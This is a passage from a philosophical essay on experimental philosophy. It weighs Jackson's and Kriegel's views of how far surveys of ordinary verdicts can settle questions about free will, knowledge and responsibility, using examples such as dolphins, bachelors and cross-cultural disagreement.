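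Jackson imagines a complete description of the world in a small stock of basic terms, such as those of physics. The description wouldn't mention policemen or ghosts, but it would imply that there are policemen and, presumably, that there are no ghosts. To work this out from the description, we would need to know what it takes to be a policeman or a ghost. In Kriegel's simpler example, half of the thirty-year-old Spaniards in 1900 were men, and 20% of those men were unmarried. It follows that 10% of thirty-year-old Spaniards were bachelors, but only given that a bachelor is an unmarried man.

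1. A complete description of the world in basic terms wouldn't use the word "free".
2. To tell from that description whether anyone acts freely, we need to know what would count as acting freely.
3. Our concept of free action determines what would count.
4. So we need facts about the concept, along with facts about the world, to find out whether anyone acts freely.

This gives surveys a limited but real use. They can help to show what we are looking for, but not whether it exists.

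Step 3 is the most doubtful. People once thought it obvious that dolphins are fish. If their concept of a dolphin had been a list of such obvious statements, nothing in the sea would have matched it, yet dolphins existed all along. Hilary Putnam's work suggests that concepts such as water pick out whatever stuff we find around us, even if we are wrong about its nature. On this view, someone who wants to learn about dolphins should ask a biologist, just as Fedyk would ask a physicist about hadrons.

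Bachelors, unlike dolphins, have no hidden nature for scientists to discover, and someone who knows how we use the word knows what a bachelor is. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether knowledge and free will are more like dolphins or bachelors. Hilary Kornblith treats knowledge as a natural kind, which scientists can study in animals as well as people. On his view, we learn about as much about knowledge from verdicts on Gettier cases as people once learned about dolphins from their opinions about fish. Free action is harder to treat this way, because it is difficult to say what a scientist would examine without first deciding what counts as free.

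Kriegel thinks philosophers can work out a concept's main outlines from the armchair and need experiments only for its finer details. He suggests that if participants had reversed the usual answers about Knobe's chairman, saying that the chairman helped the environment intentionally but didn't harm it intentionally, most readers would have concluded that the experiment had gone wrong. He is probably right about this case, where he thinks philosophers tend to share the majority's verdicts. But the point doesn't hold for free will, where philosophers on each side have claimed that common sense agrees with them, and readers had no shared expectation that would lead them to dismiss a surprising result.

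Kriegel also thinks that when another culture gives different verdicts, we should usually conclude that its nearest word expresses a slightly different concept. English uses "know" where French has both *savoir* and *connaître*, so neither French verb means exactly the same as "know". If a man holds up a coffee mug and praises his new "tiger", we assume he is using the word oddly, not that he has mistaken a mug for an animal.

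This reasoning is sensible about mugs, but if we always used it, we would hardly ever count people as disagreeing. Two people who give opposite verdicts on whether eating meat is wrong normally share a concept of wrongness and really disagree about meat. Kriegel's rule works best when we have independent evidence that the words differ in meaning, like the evidence about the Bengali verb *jáná*. Without it, different verdicts could come from different concepts or from a mistake, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

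Jackson's argument also assumes that our concept is consistent enough for something in the world to fit it. On average, participants in the large cross-cultural study thought that Bill had little control over what he did but still deserved blame. If our ordinary idea of responsibility requires control and also implies that Bill is to blame, nothing can satisfy both demands, and philosophers will have to recommend giving one of them up. We would need an argument to decide which one people ought to keep, because a survey could only show which one they would be more reluctant to lose.
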